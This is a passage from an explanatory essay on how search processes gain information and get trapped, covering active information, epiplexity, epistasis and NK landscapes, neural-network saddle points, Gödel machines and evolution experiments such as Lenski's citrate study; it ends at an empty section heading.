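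Felsenstein and English make a better objection: real landscapes are much smoother than random ones for physical reasons. Distant parts of an organism usually interact weakly, so changes that are harmful or helpful separately tend to remain so when combined. A hill climber exploits this regularity even though nobody put it there to help the search. *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015) quotes a defender of the conservation argument who accepts that smoothness supplies some active information. He doubts that it supplies enough to account for biology, but adds, "I do not have a proof of this."

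Active information therefore measures how well a search suits its problem, but not where the fit came from. The search-for-a-search argument also shares a weakness with the no-free-lunch theorem, since it assumes nature or the designer picks a search blindly from all possible searches. Dembski still defends the principle, and in *Nature's Missing Law of Information* he announced a monograph subtitled "Search Processes Only Redistribute Existing Information".

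A designer who assumes that small changes usually have small effects has stated a general fact that might help with thousands of problems, but has not stated the solution to any of them. A commenter in *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, a forum thread, recalls a critic who insisted that a genetic algorithm (a search modelled on breeding) was only returning what its programmer had put in, but who failed to find its solution himself. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests a sensible test. If the answer was already in the program in any useful sense, someone who has read the program should be able to state it.

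### Short programs that take too long to run

Algorithmic information theory offers a more exact version of Samuel's claim. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the bound

K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*f*) + *c*,

where *f* is a program, *x* is its input and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on either. For a search, *f* includes the evaluator, and *x* is the data together with any random bits. The proof takes one step. Join the shortest program for *x* to the shortest program for *f*, add a fixed piece of code that runs one on the other, and the whole is a program that prints the result. The shortest such program can't be longer than this one.

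The bound doesn't average over unrealistic problems, so the objections to no free lunch don't apply to it. It also holds for AlphaZero. The rules of chess and the learning program are short, and if the random numbers come from a fixed seed, running the program again on identical hardware would in principle reproduce the network's weights. Those weights fill megabytes, but their Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the length of this short description.

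But Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for running time. A program that plays perfect chess by following every line of play to its end would fit on a few pages, though no computer could finish calculating its first move. Perfect chess is therefore simple by this measure, so a low limit on complexity doesn't stop a program from playing perfectly.

By this measure, someone who multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and publishes the product has also published the primes, because a short program can recover them by trying every divisor. But no known method can do this in a practical time on existing computers. Treating the primes as known makes the mistake Turing described, of assuming that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. High complexity is also not valuable in itself, since a long record of coin tosses has nearly the maximum complexity for a string of its length.

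A related result from Claude Shannon's theory of communication does set a practical limit. Nothing computed from data alone can contain more information about the world than the data does. This is why Thompson could not have replaced running circuits on his chip with any amount of calculation.

### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes running time into account. From the programs that assign probabilities to data within a time limit *T*, they choose the program *P** that minimises its own length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The length of *P** is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The expected number of bits is the data's *time-bounded entropy*, which measures the part that looks random to such an observer.

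By this measure, computation can create information. A cryptographic random number generator expands a short secret seed of *k* bits into *n* bits that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer without the seed, the time-bounded entropy rises by almost *n* − *k* bits, although the generator is deterministic. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. But the new bits are useless for prediction, and the epiplexity stays close to zero.

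To look for computation that creates structure, the researchers used cellular automata, which are rows of black or white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language-model networks to predict the last row from the first. The networks quickly learned a simple pattern under rule 15, made no progress under rule 30, and kept improving slowly under rule 54, where they learned much more structure. The three rules are equally short and took the same amount of computation, so neither the length of a program nor its running time determines how much there is to learn from its output.

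A network can also learn a procedure that was not used to generate its training data. In another experiment, each example began with a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols follows which, with some rows missing, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the complete table. The generating program only had to look up the probabilities in the table. To predict well, a network had to use the rows it was given and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, and the trained networks learned to do both.

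Epiplexity is hard to measure. Finzi and colleagues estimate it from how a network's error falls during training, and their simpler method typically gives values several times higher than their more rigorous one. They have proved only that, for some data, epiplexity grows with the logarithm of the data's length, which is very little structure. They stress that structure learned from data may be irrelevant to a given task. The theory makes it reasonable to say that AlphaZero's training produced knowledge, but it doesn't measure how good that knowledge is.

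The amount also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that if a learner receives the code of the simulator that produced its data, the epiplexity can collapse. This happens only if the learner has time to run the code. AlphaZero's designers had all of its code, but they could not have known what it would learn without thousands of hours on specialised chips.

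### How many bits selection supplies

Choosing one of *N* candidates supplies at most log₂ *N* bits of information. In Ashby's plumber example, a man's choice between two names supplies 1 bit, and his secretary's selection from 50,000 directory entries supplies 15.6 bits.

A keep-or-discard verdict has two possible outcomes, so it supplies at most 1 bit. A thousand verdicts supply at most 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 typed characters. They usually supply less. If a search discards 95 per cent of its proposals, its verdicts are fairly predictable and supply about 0.29 bits each on average. Noise reduces the information further. A verdict that is wrong one time in four, as in the noisy comparison of 000 with 010 in the first section, supplies at most 0.19 bits.

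The amount of information a search gains also depends on whether it tests candidates all at once or in sequence. If a designer tests 1,000 candidates at once and keeps the best, the choice supplies only about 10 bits of information, and doubling the number of candidates adds one more. A thousand accept-or-reject decisions made in sequence can supply up to 1,000 bits, because each proposal builds on what the search has already kept. That works only if partial progress raises the score, as in the easy version of Ashby's thousand-component problem.

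Richer feedback supplies more information. Telling a language model which of 50,000 possible words came next in a text can supply up to 15.6 bits, the same as the directory. Gradient descent can therefore put far more information into a network's weights than a series of verdicts can put into its architecture.

These limits apply to the information that selection supplies, not to the quality of the result. A thousand bits can single out one possibility among 10^301. Selection has to supply less information when a larger share of the proposals are good. If one in a million is good, about 20 bits are enough to identify it, whether it is a single number or an entire research paper.

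### Prior, world and computation

The designer's prior includes the search space, the move set, the learning method and whatever makes some proposals more likely than others. It can contain the whole answer, as in the weasel program, or only a general assumption about which changes are worth trying. Facts about the world that the designer doesn't know must come from data or from tests. Computation can't supply those facts, but it can work out consequences that nobody had time to derive.

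An evaluator may provide any of these. Playing a tone through Thompson's chip tests how the physical chip behaves. When AlphaZero plays chess against itself, the result follows from the rules and the program, so the evaluator supplies the outcome of a computation, which is still new to the designers.

| Result | Designer's prior | Data and tests of the world | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel phrase | The phrase itself | Nothing | Matching the letters |
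| AlphaZero at chess | Rules, network structure and learning method | Nothing about chess beyond its rules | Nearly all of its judgement of positions |
| Network for modular addition | Network structure, training method and the correct sums | Nothing | The method of adding with waves |
| Thompson's circuit | The scoring rule and the method of breeding circuits | How that piece of silicon behaves | Breeding and comparing configurations |

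Neural architecture search draws on all three, because an architecture's score depends on data collected from the world and on a training run that nobody can do by hand. But a hundred training runs that each end in a decision to keep or discard the architecture provide at most 100 bits of information. If the final design takes 2,000 bits to specify, at least 1,900 of them came from the search space, the proposals or chance. The bits from the training runs may still determine whether the design works, and may be information that no designer could have supplied. When a language model proposes the architectures, its prior also includes much of the published literature, which already counts as designer knowledge.

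## What makes a landscape trap a search

A search that stops at a local optimum gains nothing from its remaining tests. In the three-component example, the design 000 is a trap because of epistasis. The first two components help only if the designer adds both. Interactions of this kind are necessary for a trap, but they don't always produce one.

### Kinds of epistasis

Geneticists classify epistasis by whether one change can reverse the effect of another. In *magnitude epistasis*, one change alters how helpful the other is but never makes it harmful. In *simple sign epistasis*, only one of the two changes is helpful or harmful depending on whether the other is present. In *reciprocal sign epistasis*, this is true of both changes. The table of eight designs contains all three kinds.

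| Kind | Components compared | Effect of adding the first of the pair | Effect of adding the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | First and second, with the third present | +0.02 alone, +0.16 with the other | +0.04 alone, +0.18 with the first |
| Simple sign | First and third, without the second | −0.05 alone, +0.02 with the other | −0.10 alone, −0.03 with the first |
| Reciprocal sign | First and second, without the third | −0.05 alone, +0.04 with the other | −0.02 alone, +0.07 with the first |

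A landscape can have more than one peak only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis, which means that two changes lower the score when either is made first and raise it when the other follows. Frank Poelwijk and colleagues proved this in 2011, and *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions* (Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova, 2022) outlines the argument. Suppose a landscape has two peaks and no neighbours with equal scores, and take the path of single changes between the peaks that dips least. The designs just before and just after its lowest point both score higher than that point. Making the two changes between them in the opposite order gives a second route through a different design. If that design scored higher than the lowest point, the path could go through it and dip less, which contradicts the choice of path. Both routes therefore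 lead down before they lead up, so the two changes show reciprocal sign epistasis.

In the example, the path from 000 to 111 that dips least goes through 010 and 110. Its lowest point is 010, at 0.58. The alternative, 100, is lower, at 0.55. Saona and colleagues also prove that the number of reciprocal cases is at least the number of peaks minus one. The example has two peaks and exactly one reciprocal case.

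Simple sign epistasis can't create a second peak by itself, but it can lengthen a climb. Ribeca, Castro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* that a landscape contains uphill routes that make a change and later undo it if and only if it contains simple sign epistasis. A search at 001 can reach 000 in one step by removing the third component. A search that accepts the first improvement it finds might instead take three steps, by adding the first component (0.52), removing the third (0.55), and then removing the first again (0.60).

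### The NK model

In the 1980s the American biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed the NK model, a family of artificial landscapes with adjustable epistasis. N is the number of yes/no choices. Each choice adds to the score an amount, drawn at random in advance, that depends on its own setting and those of K other choices. With N = 10 and K = 2, each choice has a table of eight amounts, one for each combination of three settings, so 80 random numbers determine the scores of all 1,024 designs.

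With K = 0, each choice has a better setting regardless of the others, so there is one peak and a climb reaches it in at most N steps. Raising K makes the landscape more rugged. With K = N − 1, changing any one choice replaces all N amounts, so the scores of neighbouring designs are unrelated. White and colleagues' formula for the expected number of local optima then becomes 2^N/(N + 1), as in *Local Optima Networks* (2014). For N = 10, that is about 93. *Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes* (2013) explains that a design and its N neighbours are equally likely to have the highest of their N + 1 scores, so each of the 2^N designs is a local optimum with probability 1/(N + 1).

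A landscape has far fewer traps when each part of a design interacts with only some of the others. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) describes a landscape with N = 16 and K = 5 that has 296 peaks, while a fully random one would have about 3,855. In the first landscape, local peaks scored on average 81 per cent as much as the best design, compared with 60 per cent for all designs. A search stuck on an average local peak would therefore still have made about half of the possible improvement over an average design.

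Traps can also get worse as N grows. In the fully random case, each design's score is in effect an average of N random numbers, and these averages vary less as N increases. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a typical local optimum scores about 0.65 with ten choices, 0.57 with a hundred and 0.53 with a thousand. The average design scores 0.5 whatever N is, while the best design in a large landscape scores about 0.8. Researchers call this decline of local optima toward the average the complexity catastrophe.

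How a landscape traps a search depends on which choices interact, as well as on N and K. *Local Optima Networks* reports no notable difference between landscapes in which each choice interacts with its K nearest neighbours and those in which it interacts with K others at random, but Ribeca and colleagues point to later work proving that the arrangement does matter. In an extreme case, the choices form separate blocks. If twelve choices form four blocks of three, with fully random scores inside each block and no interaction between blocks, each block has two local optima on average and the whole landscape has sixteen. But someone who knew the blocks could find the best design in 32 tests by trying each block's eight settings separately. The number of traps indicates how hard a landscape is for hill climbing, but the problem may be much easier for a method that uses its structure.

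Sparse interactions produce more detours than traps. In a fully random landscape, each kind of epistasis accounts for a third of all cases. If instead each of 101 choices interacts with ten others chosen at random, an approximate formula from Ribeca and colleagues gives 22 per cent simple epistasis and 3 per cent reciprocal. That 3 per cent is still about 160 of the 5,050 pairs of changes available at each design.

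### How extra choices open exits

Each extra choice gives a design one more neighbour, which may be a way out. Suppose the designer in the example can also include a fourth component, with these scores:

| First three components | Score without the fourth | Score with the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 001 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 010 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 011 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
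| 101 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 110 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 111 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

With the fourth component written as a fourth digit, the old trap is 0000. Steepest climbing now goes from 0000 to 0001 (0.61), 0101 (0.63), 1101 (0.66), 1111 (0.68) and 1110 (0.70). The first and last designs both lack the fourth component, but adding it temporarily creates a path on which every step raises the score. The original eight scores are unchanged, so there is still reciprocal sign epistasis between the first two components. But the larger landscape has only one peak, which shows that reciprocal sign epistasis is not sufficient for a trap.

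Biologists call such a route an extra-dimensional bypass. A bypass can also go through a third option for an existing choice. In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (2016), Wu, Dai and colleagues examined about 20,000 reciprocal cases in a protein and found a bypass of this second kind in more than 40 per cent of them.

The scores in the table were chosen so that the bypass works. If they were random and unrelated, 000 would have the best score among itself and its three neighbours, and the new neighbour added by one extra choice would beat it only one time in five. Ten extra choices would open at least one exit 71 per cent of the time, but that exit might lead only to another trap. As the number of choices in a fully random landscape rises from three to ten, the share of designs that are local optima falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 11, while their expected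 number rises from 2 to 93. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* (2025) finds that this number grows at nearly the same exponential rate as the number of designs. Extra choices make any given design less likely to be a trap, but they don't guarantee that a climb will end at the best design.

### Drifting among equal scores

A search can sometimes escape a local optimum by moving through several designs with equal scores. If a design consists of a thousand yes/no choices, and even if only 1 per cent of single changes leave the score the same, each design has ten neighbours with the same score. *Adaptive multiscapes* argues that once designs have on average at least one such neighbour, they typically form networks that run through the whole space. A search that accepts equal scores can drift along such a network, testing new neighbours at each step.

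Drift helps most when those neighbours are varied. Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026) studied landscapes in which many genetic sequences produce the same molecular form and each form has a random score, in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*. They show that a plateau, meaning a connected set of sequences with the same form, is a peak that can trap a search with probability 1/(*e* + 1), where *e* is the number of different forms among its neighbours. A plateau that borders 99 other forms is a trap one time in a hundred, while an equally large plateau that borders only four is a trap one time in five.

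A population usually moves much faster by drifting among equally good designs than by passing through worse ones. van Nimwegen (1999), in *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, calculates that the difference is several orders of magnitude. If there is no level route, a population is most likely to cross a valley where it is narrowest, even if it is shallower elsewhere. But designs on a plateau all score the same, so a search for the single exit from a large plateau may do no better than testing designs at random.

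### The landscape of network weights

A network's weights vary continuously, and gradient descent can get trapped at a local minimum of the error. The search slows near any *critical point*, a setting of the weights at which the error has zero slope in every direction. A critical point is a minimum if the error curves upwards in every direction, and a *saddle point*, shaped like a mountain pass, if it curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

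One simple network multiplies its input by a weight, *a*, then by another, *b*, and should return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, its squared error is (1 − *ab*)². At *a* = *b* = 0 the slope is zero and the error is 1. Changing one weight alone leaves the error at 1, but raising both to 0.5 lowers it to 0.56, so this point is a saddle. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 gives zero error, so the solutions form continuous curves.

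Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argue in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddle points are the main obstacle in large networks and that bad local minima are rare. Their reasoning resembles the example of the fourth component. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a critical point with ten directions would be a minimum about one time in a thousand, and one with a million directions almost never. Real curvatures aren't independent, so Dauphin and colleagues rely on results about random smooth functions. In these functions, critical points with higher error have a larger share of directions that curve downwards, so local minima tend to have errors close to the lowest possible.

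They tested this on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images from two standard collections. The critical points they found followed the predicted relation between error and the number of downward directions. This supports the theory for that network, but it doesn't show that large networks have no bad minima. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* notes that in random smooth landscapes the numbers of local optima and saddle points both grow exponentially with dimension, so local optima can be very numerous even if they are a tiny share of critical points.

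Saddle points can delay a search for so long that they look like minima. Suppose the weights start one millionth of a unit from a saddle point along a downward direction, and the step size is 0.1. If the curvature is −1, each step increases the distance by 10 per cent, and the weights are a full unit away after 145 steps. If the curvature is −0.001, reaching that distance takes about 138,000 steps. Newton's method, which divides each step by the curvature, speeds up progress in flat directions, but where the curvature is negative it reverses the step and moves the weights towards the saddle. Dauphin and colleagues divide by the curvature's absolute value instead, and their method outperformed the standard ones on several networks.

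Large networks also have many equivalent solutions. Suppose two trained networks have the same layout, with one hidden layer, but each uses a different half of the hidden units and ignores the rest. Setting the first network's idle units to the second network's values doesn't change its output, because the output doesn't yet depend on them. Gradually reducing the influence of the first half while increasing that of the second then produces a weighted average of the two networks' outputs, whose squared error never exceeds that of the worse network. A low-error path therefore connects the two solutions. Researchers have also found curved low-error paths between separately trained networks that had no idle half, although error is often much higher along the straight line between such networks.

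### Small networks and parity

Small networks can have real traps. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a ReLU with one weight *w* should output 2 for an input of 1, and 1 for an input of −1. If *w* = 2, the unit gets the first example right and outputs 0 for the second, for a total squared error of 1. If *w* = −1, it gets the second right and outputs 0 for the first, for an error of 4. To get from −1 to 2, the weight has to pass through 0, where the error is 5. Gradient descent that starts with a small negative weight therefore ends at −1, the worse minimum.

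Adding units makes the trap less likely. A network that adds up the outputs of several such units can fit both examples exactly if some weights start positive and others negative. With small random starting weights, it fails only when all the weights have the same sign, which happens half the time with two units but one time in 512 with ten. This agrees with the idea that adding dimensions helps a search avoid traps, though larger networks on harder tasks may have traps that extra units don't remove.

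Parity problems are difficult for a different reason, which is that the gradient barely depends on the solution. Suppose a network receives 30 random yes/no inputs and must output whether the number of yeses within a secret subset is odd. There are about a billion possible subsets, and the correct answers for any two of them agree on exactly half of all input combinations. The secret subset affects the gradient only through the correlation between the correct answers and the changes in output caused by a small change to a weight. Because the answers for different subsets are uncorrelated, the squares of these correlations across all billion subsets add up to the average squared change in output. For a typical subset, the correlation is therefore only about 1/33,000 of the typical change. Estimating the gradient from *B* examples adds noise of about 1/√*B* on the same scale, so the noise hides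 the signal until the network has been trained on roughly a billion examples.

This difficulty can arise without a local minimum because the gradient contains almost no information about the answer. The problem is easy to solve as a system of equations. Each example gives one equation about which inputs belong to the subset, and forty examples are nearly always enough to determine which of the 30 inputs belong. Parity is also easier for gradient descent if the designer knows that the subset is small, since there are, for example, only 4,060 subsets of three inputs.

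### Trapped or only slow

Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, distinguish getting stuck at a local peak from taking exponentially long to reach any peak. Suppose the scores of eight designs rise from 1 to 8 in the order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each design differs from the next by one choice, so the only peak is 100. Starting from 000, a search that always takes the largest improvement reaches the peak in one step. A search that always takes the smallest improvement needs seven steps and visits every design. With 30 choices in the same pattern, the long route has more than a billion steps.

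Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, proves that some NK landscapes with K = 2 have designs from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. He also shows that search can be slow on a landscape without any reciprocal sign epistasis. Such a landscape has a single peak, and every design has an uphill path to it of at most N steps, but on some of these landscapes a search that chooses among uphill steps at random almost always takes a vastly longer route. According to *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019), he argued in 2019 that computational complexity constrains biological evolution.

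Better climbing rules are unlikely to solve this in general. Kaznatcheev proves that finding even one local optimum on NK landscapes with K of 2 or more is as hard as any problem in PLS, a large class of problems where the goal is to find a candidate that no allowed move improves. A method that quickly found a local optimum on every such landscape, even without climbing, would also solve every PLS problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

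Kaznatcheev and Volgering construct landscapes where climbing is slow even though interactions between choices are sparse. The choices can be arranged in a row of overlapping groups of at most four, with every interaction inside a group, but from a certain starting design, every climb takes exponentially many steps. A different algorithm can find the global optimum quickly by working along the row and recording the best score for each setting of the choices that neighbouring groups share. Climbs are also short if choices interact only in pairs and the interactions form no closed loops. A climb through N choices then takes at most N(N + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for a hundred choices.

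These results describe worst cases on landscapes constructed to be difficult. They don't show that long climbs are common in practice, but they mean that a lack of recent progress is poor evidence of a local optimum. A search has to test every neighbour to confirm a local optimum, and if each test is a training run, the budget may run out first.

### Requiring a proof before each change

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would avoid local optima by reasoning about its own future. One part of the program works on the task, and the other searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and the goal, or *utility*, that it should maximise. It may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.

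A hill climber compares a change only with the current design and its neighbours. The Gödel machine also has to compare it with every rewrite it might find later, because it makes a change only when it can prove that changing now is better than continuing to search. If a better rewrite were worth waiting for, no such proof would exist. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, provided that its axioms are consistent.

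This guarantee applies only to the changes the machine makes, and it is relative to the axioms, the utility and the initial proof searcher. A machine that never finds a proof keeps its original program forever, even if better programs exist. Schmidhuber acknowledges that, as the logician Kurt Gödel showed, some true statements have no proof within a given set of axioms, and that a real machine can't use improvements whose proofs exceed its time or memory.

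The search for proofs is also very slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher takes at most a constant factor longer than the best proof-finding program, but that factor is about 10^34 if the best program consists of 20 instructions from a set of 50. The machine could reduce this factor by improving its own searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that the improvement was worthwhile.

Some improvements may be easy to prove, such as a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine without changing its results. It is much harder to prove that a new kind of layer will make a neural network more accurate, because the proof would need axioms about the data the network will process and a derivation of how training changes millions of weights. Schmidhuber replies that if a change has no proof of usefulness, people can't do much either. But engineers regularly adopt changes they can't prove useful,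 because they can train the network and measure the result.

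## What biological evolution shows

Natural selection also keeps changes without proof that they are useful. A mutation tends to spread if the organisms that carry it leave more offspring, regardless of how it affects the prospects of later mutations. Some people apply this to AI by citing awkward features of anatomy as evidence that step-by-step search gets trapped. Others cite the human brain as evidence that blind search can produce something no designer could have written down.

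### Five mutations in an enzyme

A biologist can look for local optima by building and measuring every combination of a few mutations. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) did this in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, using five mutations in beta-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria against penicillin and related antibiotics. They made all 32 combinations and measured the lowest dose of one such antibiotic, cefotaxime, that stopped the bacteria from growing. The dose was 0.088 micrograms per millilitre for the original enzyme and 4,100 for the enzyme with all five mutations.

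Five mutations can occur in 120 different orders. In 102 of these, at least one step fails to raise resistance, so selection for resistance would not carry a population through all five mutations. The researchers calculated that half of all populations would follow just two to four of the remaining 18 orders, depending on how strongly the size of a mutation's benefit affects its chance of spreading.

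The obstacle is sign epistasis, in which a mutation can help or harm depending on which other mutations are present. The mutation G238S speeds up the enzyme's breakdown of cefotaxime but makes the enzyme less stable. Another, M182T, stabilises the enzyme but slows it a little. M182T doesn't help on its own (the measured dose was 0.063), but when added after G238S it raises the dose from 1.4 to 32.

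These restrictions do not trap a population, because each of the 31 combinations other than the most resistant one has a neighbour with higher resistance. The landscape therefore has a single peak. A population that always takes the largest available improvement can reach it in five steps, with doses of 1.4, 360, 2,100, 2,900 and 4,100. Epistasis can therefore severely restrict the order of changes without creating a local optimum.

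Weinreich and colleagues chose mutations already known to work well together, so their result doesn't indicate how often selection would find such a set. They also counted only direct routes on which every step helps. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, describes a wider count of some 18 billion routes, of which only 27 raise resistance at every step. Roy finds that more routes are available if steps can also leave resistance unchanged.

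### A landscape with 514 peaks

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, mapped a much larger landscape. They varied nine letters of DNA in a gene of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Four possible letters at each position give 262,144 variants. The researchers measured 261,382 of them by growing the bacteria together in the drug and tracking which variants became more common.

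About 93 per cent of the variants didn't work. The researchers analysed a connected network of 135,178 variants. Those they left out were mainly broken variants whose neighbours were all broken too, so a search that started among them would find no nearby improvement to follow. The network has 514 peaks, about as many as it would have if the variants' scores were unrelated to one another, and most of the peaks score lower than the natural gene.

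| Peaks | Number | Variants with an uphill route to a typical peak of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 408 | 28 (0.02 per cent) |
| Intermediate | 32 | 7,667 (5.7 per cent) |
| High | 74 | 93,597 (69 per cent) |

In simulations by Papkou and colleagues, more than 75 per cent of populations ended at a high peak, compared with the 14 per cent expected if populations were equally likely to end at any peak. The high peaks can be reached from most of the network, and the uphill routes to them are short, averaging 6.65 steps compared with 6.06 on a perfectly smooth landscape.

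The last column of the table defines a basin more loosely than the first section does. Here, a peak's basin includes every variant from which *some* uphill route leads to that peak, so one variant can belong to the basins of many peaks. A population that starts in one peak's basin may still climb a different peak, which makes it hard to predict where any one population will end.

Ruggedness thus turned out to be a poor guide to how often populations get stuck on low peaks. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* recounts that theorists such as Kauffman had expected strong epistasis to leave them there. That would happen if low and high peaks had basins of similar size. In Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to ‘Peak’ Fitness* (2023), the ecologist James O'Dwyer notes that nobody could have simply assumed that the highest peaks would attract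 most variants.

A second landscape has a similar shape. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* examines 17,765 versions of a short stretch of DNA where a protein binds to switch genes off. The landscape has 2,092 peaks, of which only 58 work better than the natural version.

These maps cover only tiny parts of the full space. Papkou and colleagues varied three of the enzyme's 159 building blocks and held everything else constant, and the populations that climbed the peaks were simulated. Their result is good evidence that a landscape with hundreds of poor peaks can be easy to climb, but it can't show that most landscapes are.

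### The citrate experiment

Real populations can miss an improvement for years. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain. Every day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid that contains a little glucose for food, along with citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. One population began to eat the citrate after 15 years, but the other eleven still had not after 30, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton et al., 2018).

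One explanation is that the necessary mutation is extremely rare and one population was lucky. Another is that the mutation became possible or useful only after earlier ones. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that biologists call both "contingency". The two explanations lead to different predictions. If only luck mattered, a population restarted from its first day should be as likely to succeed as one restarted from its tenth year.

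Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski could run this test. They reported in 2008 that citrate users evolved again in some restarted populations, but only in those that began from samples taken after about 20,000 generations. One or more earlier mutations had therefore made the change more likely. Leon and colleagues argue that competition also mattered, because a weak ability to use citrate could succeed only after competition from other beneficial mutations had weakened, and only in a lineage that had kept the potential to evolve that ability.

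Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich disputed how hard the change was. In 2016 they reported that *E. coli* could evolve citrate use within about 100 generations when given more time with citrate as the main food. The long wait in Lenski's experiment therefore depended partly on his daily routine, which favoured fast growth on glucose.

The other eleven populations were probably not at local optima. Lenski and his colleagues found that fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations, though more and more slowly. These populations kept gaining many small improvements through selection while a much larger one was available elsewhere.

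### Crossing a valley

A population that reaches a local peak can leave it in two ways. Suppose two mutations are beneficial together, but each alone reduces the number of offspring by 1 per cent. One of them might spread through the whole population by chance, and the other can then follow. Or the other might occur in one of the few carriers of the first before they die out, which geneticists call stochastic tunnelling.

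Population size affects the two routes in opposite ways. In a population of *N* members with one copy of each gene, a harmful mutation with disadvantage *s* spreads to everyone with a probability of about (e^(2*s*) − 1)/(e^(2*Ns*) − 1), which falls roughly exponentially as *N* grows. Tunnelling succeeds at a rate of about *N* × *μ* × (*μ*/*s*) × *p* per generation, which rises with *N*. Here *μ* is the chance of each mutation per birth, and *p* is the chance that a single double mutant founds a lasting lineage.

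The table gives the average wait if each mutation occurs once in a million births and one double mutant in ten survives. It doesn't account for mutations that reverse the first one.

| Population size | Wait if the harmful mutation first spreads to everyone | Wait by tunnelling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 million generations | 1 billion generations |
| 1,000 | 24 trillion generations | 100 million generations |
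| 1,000,000 | Effectively for ever | 100,000 generations |

The middle population size does worst because it is too large for a harmful mutation to take over by chance and too small to produce many double mutants. Doubling the mutation rate cuts the tunnelling time to a quarter, but it also produces more harmful mutations of every other kind, so a population can't raise its rate indefinitely. The formula is also consistent with van Nimwegen's conclusion that a valley's width matters more than its depth. Making this valley ten times deeper multiplies the tunnelling time by ten, whereas adding a second harmful step multiplies it by 10,000.

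Larger populations also tend to reach higher fitness early on, before they have to cross a valley. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* finds this pattern in simulations on eight measured landscapes, though an intermediate size did best on two of them.

### Wright's shifting balance

Wright proposed that a species split into small, partly isolated groups could have the advantages of both small and large populations. In his shifting-balance theory, chance first moves some groups into a valley of lower fitness. Selection then moves a few of them up a higher peak. Finally, these groups grow and send out migrants, who spread the better combination of genes to the rest of the species.

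The table shows why the idea is attractive. An undivided population of a million organisms needs about 100,000 generations to cross. If it is divided into 10,000 isolated groups of 100, any one group still needs about 3 million generations, but the first group to cross will do so in about 7,000.

Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli published the best-known critique in 1997. They accepted that each stage could happen but doubted that the whole sequence happens often. Groups have to be isolated enough for chance to dominate selection, yet connected enough for the better combination to spread. In a sexual species, migrants who join a group on a lower peak mostly mate with locals, and their children inherit only part of the combination that made the migrants successful. Coyne and colleagues also thought that ordinary selection in large populations could explain nearly all known adaptations,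 which was close to Fisher's view in the 1930s.

Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight replied in 1998 that experiments on flour beetles had shown that selection among groups is effective. Those experiments support the last stage, but under conditions the experimenters arranged. How often the conditions for the complete process occur in nature is still unresolved.

The difficulty with migrants doesn't apply to a computer search, because a program can copy a whole candidate from one group to another without mixing it with anything. Running the groups would still take too much computation, since seven thousand generations of a million organisms amount to 7 billion births, and no architecture search could train that many networks.

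### The retina and the laryngeal nerve

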